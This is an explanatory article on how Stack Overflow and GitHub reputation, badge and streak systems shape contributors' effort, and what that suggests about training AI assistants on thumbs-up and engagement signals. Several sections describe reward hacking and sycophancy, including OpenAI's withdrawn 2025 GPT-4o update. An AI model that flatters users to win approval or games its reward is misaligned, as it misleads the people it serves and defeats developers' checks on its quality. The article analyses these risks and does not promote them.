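# What gamified reputation systems reveal about training assistants on user engagement feedback

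## Scores from users' reactions, on websites and in AI training

A reputation system is a website's set of rules for turning other users' reactions, and a contributor's own activity, into a public score, badge or rank. Question-and-answer sites, online schools and encyclopedias use these systems to encourage the unpaid work they depend on. Companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT now collect users' reactions too, such as a thumbs-up under an answer or a return visit the next day, and some use them to train the assistant. It is hard to measure how good an answer is, so both the websites and the AI companies use a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for what the designer wants.

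### Points, privileges and badges on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a free site where programmers answer each other's questions. Liu and Miao (2016), in *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems*, write that it launched in 2008 and that reputation points are its main incentive. Every user starts with one point. Readers vote posts up or down, which raises or lowers the author's total.

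Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the company's business product, lists the points users gain and lose under a scheme that follows the public site's. The author of a question or answer gains 10 points for each upvote and loses 2 for each downvote. An answer's author gains 15 more if the person who asked the question accepts it. A user who downvotes somebody else's answer loses 1 point. Users can gain at most 200 points a day from votes and suggested edits combined, so twenty upvotes reach the limit. Points from accepted answers and bounties (points that one user offers another for a good answer) don't count toward it.

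An accepted answer with three upvotes and one downvote therefore earns 43 points. An answer with ten upvotes and ten downvotes earns 80, because an upvote adds more points than four downvotes remove. High reputation is therefore good evidence that many people approved of someone's posts, but weak evidence of how many disapproved. Staff can also change how many points a vote is worth. In 2016, Liu and Miao recorded 5 points for each upvote on a question, half the present figure.

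Users gain privileges as they earn points. Meta Stack Exchange, the forum where users discuss the rules, lists the thresholds for established sites in the network. A user needs 15 points to vote up, 125 to vote down, 2,000 to edit other people's posts freely, 3,000 to vote to close questions, and 10,000 to use some of the moderators' tools. The users who can vote, edit and close questions are therefore those whom earlier voters liked.

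Users earn badges as well as points. Stack Overflow (2021) counted 95 kinds, in bronze, silver and gold, and more than 66 million awards to 8.6 million users. Many are threshold badges, which a contributor gets for repeating an action a fixed number of times. Illuminator, for editing and answering 500 questions, had only 139 holders. Popular Question depends on other people, since the question must reach 1,000 views. Fanatic requires visiting the site on 100 consecutive days, and a user can earn it without writing anything.

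These rewards require different things of people. Points accumulate without limit, and a point earned from a question counts the same as one earned from an answer. A badge is all or nothing and usually concerns one kind of contribution. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, note that badges lack the direct competition of leaderboards and the exchangeability of currency-like rewards. They also distinguish between a badge's two functions, summarising what someone has achieved and motivating more work. A streak adds the threat of loss, because one missed day resets the count to zero. A leaderboard ranks users against each other, so one user can rise only if another falls. Stack Overflow publishes such rankings by week, month, quarter and year.

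Which behavior is rewarded probably matters as much as the form of the reward. Yahoo! Answers, a rival question site that Liu and Miao describe, gave 1 point for logging in each day, 5 for posting any answer, and another 10 if that answer was chosen as best. Ten hasty answers that nobody liked therefore earned more points (50) than three best answers (45). Stack Overflow gives no points for posting an answer; users earn them when someone else reacts to it. AI developers have the same choice between rewarding approval and rewarding use.

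Stack Overflow's points scheme still operates in 2026, but the site receives far fewer questions. Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports 969 new questions in September 2026, about 32 a day, against 207,169 in March 2014, the busiest month, or nearly 6,700 a day. These figures leave out deleted questions, and because questions from older months have had longer to be deleted, the true fall may be steeper. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found high-reputation users withdrawing at an accelerating rate. The company disputes that the site is dying. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's senior vice president of community, who says that AI developers train models on the site's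 answers and that programmers now visit to check what an AI told them.

Meanwhile, the company has loosened the link between points and privileges. Stack Overflow (2025) introduced "free votes" for newcomers with too few points to vote. In the original design, a free vote changed the score readers saw on a post but gave its author no points. Stack Overflow (2026) then opened its public chat rooms, which had required 20 points, to every registered user.

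In June 2026 Stack Overflow released a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, an exchange where coding agents (AI programs that write and run software with some independence) post solutions and report whether other agents' solutions worked (Stack Overflow, 2026). Agents earn reputation for verifying solutions but not for creating posts. The company reasons that plausible answers have become easy to produce but not easy to check. It also ties each agent's record to its human owner's reputation.

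### How an assistant learns from ratings

An assistant begins as a language model that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it to answer people well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT does this. The model first learns to imitate good responses that people or existing models wrote. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, comes next, and one round of it goes like this:

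1. The model receives a prompt and writes one or more answers.
2. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The process repeats with other prompts, a great many times.

The model's current tendency to give one answer rather than another is its policy. Training shifts the policy toward whatever scores well.

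People cannot read every answer that a model writes during training. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would have thought. In the usual recipe, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model assigns each answer a score, r, and training fits those scores so that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

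If answers A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores three points higher, about 95%. For a thumbs-up button, where the user sees only one answer, a reward model can instead predict the chance of a click.

Either way, the policy is trained to score well on a reward model's imperfect predictions of human reactions. If the reward model overrates long answers, training will produce long answers. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. This limits how much the reward model's errors can affect the policy, but does not remove them.

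Developers also combine several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among its considerations, and says their relative weights shape the resulting behavior. Suppose a user submits a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and has a predicted 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and has a predicted 90% chance. If the thumbs-up counts for a quarter as much as quality, the frank answer gets the higher total, 0.925 to 0.825. If the two count equally, the flattering answer does, with 1.5 to 1.3. The flattering answer is an example of sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

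### Paid annotators and ordinary users

A reward may be based on the ratings of annotators, whom the developer pays to judge answers. Annotators typically work from written guidelines and compare answers side by side. The developer chooses which prompts they see, can check their ratings against each other's, and can ask an expert to rate medical or legal answers. But annotators are rating answers to other people's questions. An annotator who judges advice about a user's quarrel with a sister doesn't know the sister and won't learn how the advice turned out.

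Unlike annotators, ordinary users are in the situation they are asking about and know what they were trying to do. They also supply enormous numbers of reactions at almost no cost. But nobody has given them guidelines, many never click a rating button, and those who click may differ from those who don't. Their feelings about the answer also affect their ratings. A user who has just heard that their code is badly designed is reacting to the bad news as well as to the assistant's work. Annotators can fall for flattery too, but they aren't the ones being flattered.

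A user signal is any recorded reaction of a user to an assistant. Explicit signals are reactions that the user means as a verdict:

- a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart on one answer
- a choice between two answers shown side by side
- a star rating or written comment

Developers infer implicit signals from behavior:

- retention, meaning whether the user is still active after a set period, such as a day or a month
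- the length of a conversation, or the number of messages in it
- whether the user asks for the answer again, or rephrases the question
- whether the user copies, accepts or edits the work, for instance by keeping a suggested line of code

Retention and conversation length measure engagement, meaning how often, how long or how intensively people use a product. They are hard to interpret because a forty-message conversation may come from a user who is enjoying it or from one who can't get a clear answer. Accepted code is closer to what the developer wants, but a programmer can accept a line that fails a week later. Among explicit signals, OpenAI considers the thumbs-down often useful because it usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because users can give it to an answer for being accurate or for being pleasing.

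### Four uses of a user signal

"Training on user feedback" can refer to quite different practices, and the risk depends heavily on which one a developer has in mind.

Reinforcement learning can use the signal, or a reward model's prediction of it, as the reward for each answer. Of the ways to use the signal, this one optimizes for it most strongly, because every update moves the policy toward whatever raises the score, including answers that no user has seen yet.

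**A developer can use users' reactions to select training examples**, keeping the conversations that users liked and training the model to imitate them. This filtering can favor a bad habit the model already has, but a single round cannot move the model far beyond answers it has already given. Repeated rounds, each using the answers users liked from the previous model, come closer to using the reactions as a reward.

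Companies also use these reactions to decide whether to launch a model, usually through an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares what they do. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Although the choice is only among a few finished models, a company that makes it many times a year and always picks the version users like more is still selecting for being liked.

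After a model launches, staff monitor users' reactions for signs of trouble, such as a jump in thumbs-down ratings. The model doesn't change until somebody decides to act, and that person can first read the conversations to try to find out why the reactions changed.

A signal can serve several of these purposes at once, but if thumbs-up data shaped the reward, an A/B test that counts thumbs-up is a poor check on the result. The test misses the same faults as the reward, so a model that has learned to please users will pass it.

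The same division exists on Stack Overflow. A vote rewards the author, helps readers sort answers, and counts toward the privileges needed to moderate. Free votes, in their original form, still helped readers sort answers but did not reward the author.

### Matching the parts

| | Stack Overflow | Assistant trained on user signals |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A human contributor | The policy |
| Who rates | Other users, through votes and acceptance | Users, often through a reward model that predicts their reactions |
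| Who sets the rules | The company, with advice from its community | The developer, who picks the signals and their weights |
| What the score changes | What a person chooses to do next | How likely the model is to give similar answers |
| What the designer really wants | Correct answers that later readers can reuse | Accurate answers that serve the user's interests |

One mismatch in the second row is who reads the answer. An assistant's answer usually has one reader, who asked because they didn't know. On Stack Overflow, many strangers read the answer besides the person who asked, and some of them are experts who can vote it down.

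### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" to mean the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Stack Overflow's Autobiographer badge rewards users for filling in the "about me" section of their profile, presumably so that readers can learn who is answering them. The badge uses the presence of text in that section as a proxy for useful information. By the company's 2021 count, about 600 people earned the badge by copying in the placeholder text, which met the rule but told readers nothing about them. They were a tiny share of the 8.6 million badge holders, so the case shows how a proxy can fail but is no evidence that most badges fail this way.

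In AI training, the corresponding term is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. Reward hacking does not require intent. If empty answers score well, training makes them more common, whether or not anything in the model represents them as a trick. When the reward is users' approval, sycophancy is one form that reward hacking can take.

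In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward and releasing a noticeably more sycophantic model. Researchers had by then spent years measuring how points, badges and votes affect people. Findings that depend on anticipation may not transfer to models at all, because a contributor can see a badge coming and plan to earn it, whereas training changes a model based on scores for answers it has already given. Findings about what raters approve of have a better chance of transferring, because the raters are human in both systems.

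## How badges and streaks change effort near a target

Steering is a change in how much, or what, a person contributes because a badge or other reward is in reach. It is an example of the goal-gradient hypothesis in psychology, which holds that effort rises as a reward gets closer. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) traces the hypothesis to Clark Hull's 1932 work on animals in mazes. It also describes a later study in which coffee-shop customers with loyalty cards bought coffee more often as they got closer to a free cup. Customers who never finished their cards showed no noticeable change. The coffee researchers couldn't count those customers, so they couldn't say how common the effect was among everyone who took a card. Most research on badges has the same gap, because it follows only the people who earned them.

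### A model of a user approaching a badge

Anderson and colleagues start with a user who, without badges, divides their actions in fixed proportions, p. For example, p might be 10% voting on questions, 20% voting on answers and 70% everything the user does away from the site. Because the model counts activity away from the site as an action, it can cover both spending more time on the site and doing different things there.

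Three other quantities matter:

- V is the badge's value to the user, who receives it at every step after earning the badge.
- θ is the survival probability, the chance that the user stays to take another step. If θ is 0.99, a user takes 100 steps on average before leaving for good.
- g(x,p) = ‖x − p‖² is the cost of acting in proportions x instead of the preferred p. It is the sum of the squared differences between the chosen and preferred shares.

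If the user above shifts from 10/20/70 to 20/15/65, the penalty for departing from habit is 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.015. Shifting twice as far, to 30/10/60, raises it to 0.06, four times as much, because the penalty grows with the square of the shift.

If a is the user's record of actions so far, the value of being at that point and acting in proportions x is

U(x_a) = Σ_b I_b(a)·V_b + θ·Σ_i x_a,i·U(x_(a+e_i)) − g(x_a, p).

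The first term adds up the badges the user already holds (I_b is 1 if the record qualifies for badge b and 0 otherwise). The second is the expected value of the next position. With probability x_a,i the user adds one action of type i to the record, and θ allows for the chance that the user leaves first. The third term subtracts a penalty for departing from habit.

This equation defines the value of each position in terms of the positions one action further on, so the calculation starts at the badge and works backward. Once the user has the badge, departing from p gains nothing, so the best choice is x = p. From the value of having the badge, we can then find the best proportions one action short of it, then two actions short, and so on back to zero.

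Only the count of rewarded actions matters in this calculation, since no other action brings the badge closer. If k is that count and x₁ is the share of rewarded actions, the value at each position before the badge is

U(k) = [θ·x₁·U(k+1) − g(x,p)] / [1 − θ·(1 − x₁)].

The denominator is there because a user who takes any other action stays at the same k and, unless they leave, gets another chance to move forward.

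Anderson and colleagues model a badge that requires 25 actions of one type. At first the user stays fairly close to p, their preferred mix of activities. As the count approaches 25, the share of rewarded actions climbs faster and faster, and the user does less of everything else, both on the site and away from it. After the 25th action, the user returns immediately to p.

Rough arithmetic shows how this acceleration follows from the model's other assumptions. Let V be 1 and θ be 0.99, so that the badge is worth 100 to someone who has just earned it, and suppose the user keeps to a 10% share of rewarded actions throughout. The prospect of earning the badge is worth 90.8 when the user is one action short, but only 9.0 at the start, because the user will probably leave the site before reaching 25. The last rewarded action therefore adds 9.2 to the value of that prospect, and the first adds 0.9.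 The model applies the same penalty to a given departure from habit at both points, so the user has about ten times as much reason to make one at the end.

A site could also use the model to decide where to place its badges. If the threshold is too low, the user soon passes it and stops putting extra effort into the rewarded action. If it is too high, the user is too unlikely to earn the badge for any effort to be worthwhile. In one simulation, the most effective threshold was 75, though users would have taken only about five of the rewarded actions without a badge. When Anderson and colleagues simulated two badges for the same action, the badges worked best if they were equally valuable and roughly evenly spaced. These results come from the model alone, and nobody has measured V for a real badge. The model also assumes that the user knows the rule and looks ahead.

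### Votes before and after a badge

To test the model, Anderson and colleagues used Stack Overflow's records from its launch in July 2008 to the end of 2010. They studied two voting badges. Electorate requires 600 votes on questions and a minimum ratio of question votes to answer votes, which nearly everyone with 600 question votes meets. Civic Duty requires 300 votes on questions or answers. Users can see how many votes they have cast and how many more they need.

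For each badge, the researchers selected recipients who were active for at least 60 days both before and after earning it. They set the day each person earned the badge as "day 0" and averaged the number of questions, answers, question votes and answer votes on each day around it.

Votes of the rewarded kind rose substantially before day 0, then fell almost immediately to near their earlier level. Users asked and answered about as much as before, so the extra votes came mostly from more activity on the site. However, voting on answers dropped in the days before users earned the Electorate badge, apparently because they switched to voting on questions, the only votes that counted toward the 600. Their question votes were also significantly more positive before the badge than after it, so steering may have affected which way people voted as well as how often.

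A second analysis used vote counts instead of dates. For every combination of question votes and answer votes that users had reached, the researchers calculated how often the next action was a question vote and compared this with the users' past mix. Users far from 600 question votes kept to their past mix. Close to 600, they cast more question votes than that mix predicted, with the largest excess just before the threshold. Once past it, they cast fewer.

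Both analyses average over many people, so the same curve could arise if everybody voted a little more or if a few people voted a lot more. The difference matters to a site deciding whether to add badges. There was also no comparison group of similar users without a badge to aim for.

### Phantom steering

Hoernle and colleagues found another problem with lining up users' records on the day of the award (day 0). Averaging these records can produce a peak on that day even if nobody changed their behavior. For example, someone who doesn't care about badges might cast 20 votes on half of all days, at random, and none on the rest. They can only cast their 600th vote, which earns the badge, on a day when they vote, so they always earn it on a 20-vote day. If a researcher averages the records of 1,000 such people, the chart will show 20 votes on day 0 and about 10 on every other day.

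The researchers call this phantom steering, and they prove how large it is. For a badge with a high threshold, and a user whose days are independent of each other,

expected votes on the badge day = mean + variance / mean.

In the example, each day's count is 10 votes away from the mean, so the variance is 100 and the formula gives 10 + 100/10 = 20.

The phantom peak grows as activity becomes more uneven. A person who casts exactly 10 votes every day produces no peak. Someone who casts 5 votes on nine days out of ten and 55 on the tenth also averages 10 a day, but 55% of their votes fall on the big days. The 600th vote, which earns the badge, therefore has about a 55% chance of falling on a big day, and the expected count for the badge day is 32.5 votes.

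Phantom steering can't explain everything that Anderson and colleagues saw. If activity on each day is independent, the artificial peak covers only day 0, but the real rise built up over a longer period. If busy days come in runs, the peak could be wider, but activity should then fall after day 0 about as gradually as it rose. Instead, it dropped almost at once. The second analysis sorted users by vote count and didn't align them by date. So some people do steer, but the average curves probably exaggerate how much, and they don't show how many people steer.

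To find out how many, Hoernle and colleagues studied the 6,916 people who earned the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019, using their daily question votes for five weeks on either side of the award. Their statistical model gives each person a usual level of activity, which can vary by day of the week. It adds a shared curve of departures from that level around day 0, and a strength from 0 to 1 for how closely each user follows the curve. When tested on users it had not been fitted to, this model made better predictions than one with no steering or one in which everyone steered equally.

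Of the badge earners, 20.9% followed the curve strongly, 41.8% barely followed it or ignored it, and 37.3% were in between. At the peak, those who followed it strongly cast about 15 more question votes a day than usual. After earning the badge, they almost stopped voting, a steeper fall than Anderson and colleagues had predicted. These shares depend on the researchers' cutoffs, which were deliberately loose for counting someone as following the curve strongly and strict for counting someone as unaffected.

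A longer journal version followed. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites*, covered ten weeks on either side of the award and replaced the sliding scale of strength with on-off switches, one for how often a person was active and one for how much they did on an active day. That gives four types of user, with these shares among 5,701 Electorate earners:

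| Type | Share | Before the badge | After the badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-steerers | 63.2% | Usual activity | Usual activity |
| Strong-and-steady | 19.8% | More votes on active days | Continue at a lower rate |
| Strong steerers | 13.5% | More active days and more votes on each | Close to zero |
| Dropouts | 3.5% | Slightly more active days, if any change | Close to zero |

The unaffected share is much larger than in 2020. Part of the increase probably comes from the switches, because the model now had to assign people from the middle group to one side or the other. Neither figure is a precise count, but both versions found that only a minority responded strongly.

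The journal version reports that, overall, roughly 5–30% of the people who reach a reward change their activity. The upper end comes from badges and the lower end from the reputation thresholds for privileges. At the 1,000-point threshold, about 96% of 71,795 users did not change their activity. Points are harder to steer toward than votes because users decide when to vote but have to wait for other people's upvotes to earn points.

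Hoernle and colleagues also surveyed 70 Stack Overflow users. Only 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part, compared with 87% who wanted to increase their own knowledge. Most said that privileges motivated them to seek a higher reputation, which seems to contradict the activity data. The respondents may not be typical, because they volunteered through an advertisement and received a $10 voucher. But both findings can be true, because a privilege may help to keep someone on the site for years without making them more active as they get close to earning it, and steering measures only that increase in activity.

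### Which contributors respond

Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues (2020), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, checked for phantom steering by aligning the same voting records on the day of each user's 500th, 590th, 600th and 610th vote. Only the 600th vote earns the Electorate badge, but a purely statistical peak in activity should look much the same at all four. The peak at 610 was much lower than the others, and activity had started to fall well before users reached that vote. People were slowing down after 600, so the badge must account for at least part of the pattern.

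They were mainly interested in how users differed. They looked at two badges for editing other people's posts, Strunk & White for 80 edits and Copy Editor for 500. They sorted users into three groups based on how many days a week each person typically edited and how many edits the person made on such a day. Low-activity users generally made less than one edit a week, medium-activity users between one and eight, and high-activity users more than eight.

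A month before earning the 80-edit badge, high-, medium- and low-activity users edited at rates that did not differ significantly. High-activity users then sped up sharply and stayed at the higher rate for weeks after the award. Medium-activity users sped up less and settled slightly above their old rate. Low-activity users, by far the largest group, returned to their old rate. Yanovsky and colleagues conclude that the badge prompted sustained work from the most active users.

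That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers grouped people by their typical activity over their whole time on the site, including the time after the badge. Somebody who edited heavily after the award was therefore more likely to land in the high-activity group, so the grouping itself creates some of the difference between the groups after day 0. The same pattern would also appear if people were becoming keener on editing regardless of the badge.

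Behavior around the second badge is more informative. People who went on to reach 500 edits mostly became more active between the two badges, as they more or less had to. Most of them then became much less active, when no editing badges remained. This fits the model, in which users have less reason to continue once there is no next badge to earn.

Voting was different. Most people who earned only the 300-vote badge were about as active after it as before.

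Yanovsky and colleagues also applied Hoernle and colleagues' method to their own user groups. It classed about 38% of medium-activity users as steered, but only about 12% of high-activity users. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison, in which high-activity users had the largest rise. Perhaps many of the heaviest contributors would have passed any threshold without noticing it, and badges have more influence on regular contributors with time to spare. The evidence for this is thin and comes from one company's sites.

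### GitHub's streak counters

Someone working toward a badge at 600 votes is far from it most of the time, while someone on a streak is always one day from the next target. If people work hardest near a goal, a streak should keep their effort high.

Developers' profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together, used to show counters for their current and longest streaks of consecutive days with at least one contribution. On May 19, 2016, GitHub removed both counters without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) used the removal as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as a researcher might have done. They reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers from more than 290 million contributions.

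The counters disappeared for everyone on the same date and nobody could plan for it, so a sudden change right afterward is better evidence of cause and effect than the badge curves. The day a person reaches a badge depends on their own behavior, which makes phantom steering possible.

The share of developers on a streak of more than 20 days fell soon after May 19, in one of the largest drops in three years. The drop was more gradual than those during major holidays or site outages, as one would expect if developers were each stopping when they chose. Developers already past 200 days did not react immediately. Long streaks were still rarer a year later. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 went past 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. Other things may have changed over that year, so the drop in the first weeks is the firmer result.

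Developers also made fewer contributions that look like streak maintenance. Within streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with exactly one contribution fell from 36% to 32%. Such days had been most common toward the end of a long streak, when developers had the most to lose. Moldon and colleagues doubt that contributions made just to keep a streak going were very useful, but they did not measure code quality.

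Weekend work also fell, but only slightly. Weekends accounted for 21.88% of all contributions in the year before the change and 21.79% in the year after. Among developers who had a streak of at least 20 days, the share fell from 24.33% to 23.99%. The researchers checked whether these declines were unusual by repeating the analysis as if the counters had disappeared in other weeks of 2016. No week before the real date gave a larger effect, but some weeks in September and October gave similar ones. The weekend result is therefore less convincing than the result for abandoned streaks.

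Some developers had used the counters to keep a promise to themselves. Moldon and colleagues identified about 1,600 who had copied a project for people trying to write code on 100 days in a row. Many of them stopped soon after the counters were removed. Others carried on without one, and many of those who reached 100 days stopped before 105. The round number was evidently enough of a target for them, though some may have kept count in the project's daily journal.

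The study also tested whether developers copied their friends' streaks. Developers with long streaks were connected to each other more often than chance would predict. For streaks of at least 32 days, the measure of this clustering fell by more than half after the removal, from 0.045 to 0.021. Moldon and colleagues take the decline as a sign of peer influence. But for streaks of at least 8 days the measure barely changed (0.089 before and 0.091 after), so any influence seems to have been limited to longer streaks.

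For most developers the counters made little difference. Streaks lasted 2.3 days on average whether they began on the five Mondays before the removal or the five Mondays after it. Even before the removal, only about one in 200 lasted more than a week. GitHub kept the colored calendar of daily activity, which still showed roughly how regularly each developer worked, so the experiment measures the effect of removing a number rather than hiding the whole record.

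### Ranks on a question-and-answer site

Ranks combine features of both rewards. They have thresholds, like badges, but they come in a series, so a user who reaches one can start working toward the next. Goes, Guo and Lin (2016), in *Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?*, followed contributors to a large knowledge-exchange site as they rose through its ranks. Effort increased before contributors reached a rank and dropped significantly afterward, and both effects became smaller at higher ranks.

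*Online Companion for Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?* covers 994 users at the first rank. After reaching it, they solved between 1.0 and 1.4 fewer questions per observation period, depending on the curve the researchers fitted. When effort appeared to peak depended on how the researchers measured distance from the goal. Users earn points only when the person who asked the question accepts their answer, which can take time. When the researchers counted only points already awarded, effort peaked and began to fall before users reached the rank. When they added the points users could expect from pending answers, effort rose all the way to the goal.

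Goes and colleagues infer that people count pending points and ease off once they have done enough. This is plausible, and would be another case of contributors looking ahead. It also means that the clean rise in effort up to the threshold depends on an assumption about users' expectations, which the researchers could not observe directly.

Unlike the GitHub study, this one had no outside event to help separate cause from coincidence. Almost by definition, people who reach a rank have just had a productive spell, so some decline afterwards would be normal even if they didn't care about ranks.

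### The size of the effect

The best evidence on privilege thresholds comes from a randomized experiment on Stack Overflow, reported in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2025). Between August 2023 and January 2024, Jiang sampled 12,182 users who had recently posted an answer and gave a random half of them one anonymous upvote, worth 10 points. Within three weeks, 30.5% of those who got the upvote had answered another question, compared with 26.1% of the rest.

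For some users, the extra 10 points were enough to cross a privilege threshold, which left them further from the next one. These users answered more questions afterwards, and the increase was only slightly larger among users whom the vote brought closer to a threshold but not over it. If privileges were their main reason for contributing, the users who crossed a threshold should have contributed less, as the users whom Goes and colleagues followed did.

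Jiang then fitted a model of people's motives to these results. In simulations, contributions fell to 84% of their normal level when privileges had no value to users, and to 26% when users had no social motives, such as status or the pleasure of helping. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, since the experiment removed neither motive. The participants were mostly occasional contributors, with a median of four past answers, and heavy users may care more about thresholds.

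Heavy users earn the difficult badges. Electorate earners make up only 0.18% of the people who vote on Stack Overflow, but Hoernle and colleagues found that they cast 38.4% of all votes. If a fifth of them steer strongly, that is about 4 in every 10,000 voters. A badge can therefore noticeably raise the number of votes on the site while affecting very few voters. The true number who steer is probably somewhat higher, because these studies leave out anyone who worked toward the badge but gave up before earning it.

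For a demanding badge that rewards something users can do whenever they like, a reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a third of the people who earn it clearly change their behavior while working toward it. For reputation thresholds the figure is nearer 5%, and for streak counters the change is concentrated in the small group with long streaks. People who respond can do so strongly but briefly, casting 15 extra votes a day at the peak. Some then do less than before they started, and none of these studies establishes whether the extra work before a badge outweighs the work lost after it.

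## What points, badges and likes do to the quality of contributions

The extra work people do to earn a badge helps a website only if the work is good. Stack Overflow counts a user's votes toward the Electorate badge, but not how carefully the user read the posts. Economists know this problem from paid jobs, where an employer can measure some of a worker's duties but not others.

### Counted and uncounted work

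*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Piece rates in factories raise the same worry, because a worker paid per item may make more items but worse ones. If inspectors catch the bad items, the worker may neglect the machine instead.

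In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent such as a teacher or factory worker decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but can measure only some, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The agent keeps adding effort to a task until the extra pay is no longer worth the extra effort. If work on one task makes another more tiring or uses up the same hours, raising the rate for the first draws effort away from the second. They also assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so even a worker on a fixed wage puts in some effort, which makes the model usable for volunteers.

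Suppose a volunteer on a question site spends time writing answers, which earns points, and checking them, which doesn't. At first, an hour of either is worth 6 units of satisfaction. Each hour spent on a task lowers the value of further time on that task by 1 and on the other task by 0.5. Without points, the volunteer does four hours of each, because more time on either would then be worth 6 − 4 − 2 = 0. Points raise the value of every hour of writing:

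| Value of the points for an hour of writing | Hours writing | Hours checking | Writing × checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The last column is a crude measure of value to readers, which assumes that answers are worthless if nobody checks them. As the reward grows, the volunteer works longer in total (11 hours in the last row, against 8 without points) but checks less. A small reward still helps readers because the extra answers outweigh the lost checking, but the largest reward leaves them worse off than no reward.

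Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out the best rate for the counted task, treating the agent's effort as a cost. If the employer can measure that task without error, the rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the benefit of a little more counted work, and B₂ is the benefit of a little more uncounted work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of uncounted work lost for each unit of counted work gained. In the example this ratio is 0.5, so if an hour of checking is worth more than two hours of writing, the best rate is negative and the site would do better to discourage writing.

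In the extreme case, an hour of either task is equally tiring, and any reward for the counted task makes the agent abandon the other one. If the abandoned task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though lateness is easy to measure. A builder trying to earn the bonus would skimp on attention to detail and helpful advice, which are hard to write into a contract.

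The drain does not always occur. If the two tasks don't compete (a cross-effect of 0 in the example instead of 0.5), the volunteer does six hours of checking whatever the points are worth. If writing makes checking easier, a reward for writing increases both. An employer can also monitor quality directly, or give the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. Stack Overflow does some of both, since readers vote on answers and other users can edit them. But Anderson and colleagues saw signs of a drain there. Users close to the Electorate badge, which rewards votes on questions, voted less on answers.

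### A badge for neglected work

A reward can also get people to do work that hardly anyone was doing. Stack Overflow's users label questions with tags, such as the name of a programming language, and a tag wiki explains what a tag means. The site opened tag wikis to community editing in July 2010 and soon afterwards introduced Tag Editor, a badge for a user's first tag wiki edit. By then about 6,400 users had enough reputation to edit tag wikis, but only 93 had done so.

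Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez (2017), in *Harnessing Natural Experiments to Quantify the Causal Effect of Badges*, used the badge's late introduction to estimate its effect. They took users who gained the right to edit around the launch date and estimated how quickly these users made a first edit before and after the launch. Their model allowed for some users being much keener to edit than others. Because the rate of first edits fluctuates anyway, they repeated the calculation for many other dates, as if a badge had been introduced on each. They found a stronger change than the real badge's for only 0.4% of these "virtual badges".

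The rate of first edits rose more than fourfold, which cut the average wait for a first edit by about 75%. The virtual badges make ordinary fluctuation an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out another cause at about the same time. Tag wikis were new, so part of the rise may have come from users discovering them.

Two other badges launched that month. The Investor badge, awarded for a first bounty on somebody else's question, also raised the rate of that action about fourfold. The Promoter badge, awarded for a first bounty on one's own question, had no significant effect. Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez suggest that people who badly want an answer to their own question already have enough reason to offer a bounty, so a badge adds little.

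The same explanation fits the results for different tags. After the launch, users created wikis about ten times as fast for the less popular half of tags, and no faster for the most popular 1%. A wiki for an obscure tag helps few readers, so its author has less reason to write it without a badge. This result only compares before and after, without virtual badges, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

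To estimate the badge's effect on the site, the researchers simulated Stack Overflow without it. Just after the launch, tags gained wikis faster than in the simulation, but the rate soon fell back to the simulated one. The researchers think users had by then covered the tags for which a badge added enough motivation. A badge for a first edit also gives users no reason to make a second. Stack Overflow has another badge, Research Assistant, for repeated tag-wiki edits. In *On Validation and Predictability of Digital Badges' Influence on Individual Users*, Kuśmierczyk and Nørvåg (2018) describe one user who edited faster once that badge existed and returned to the old pace after earning it. They picked this user as an illustration and stress that many others did not follow the expected pattern.

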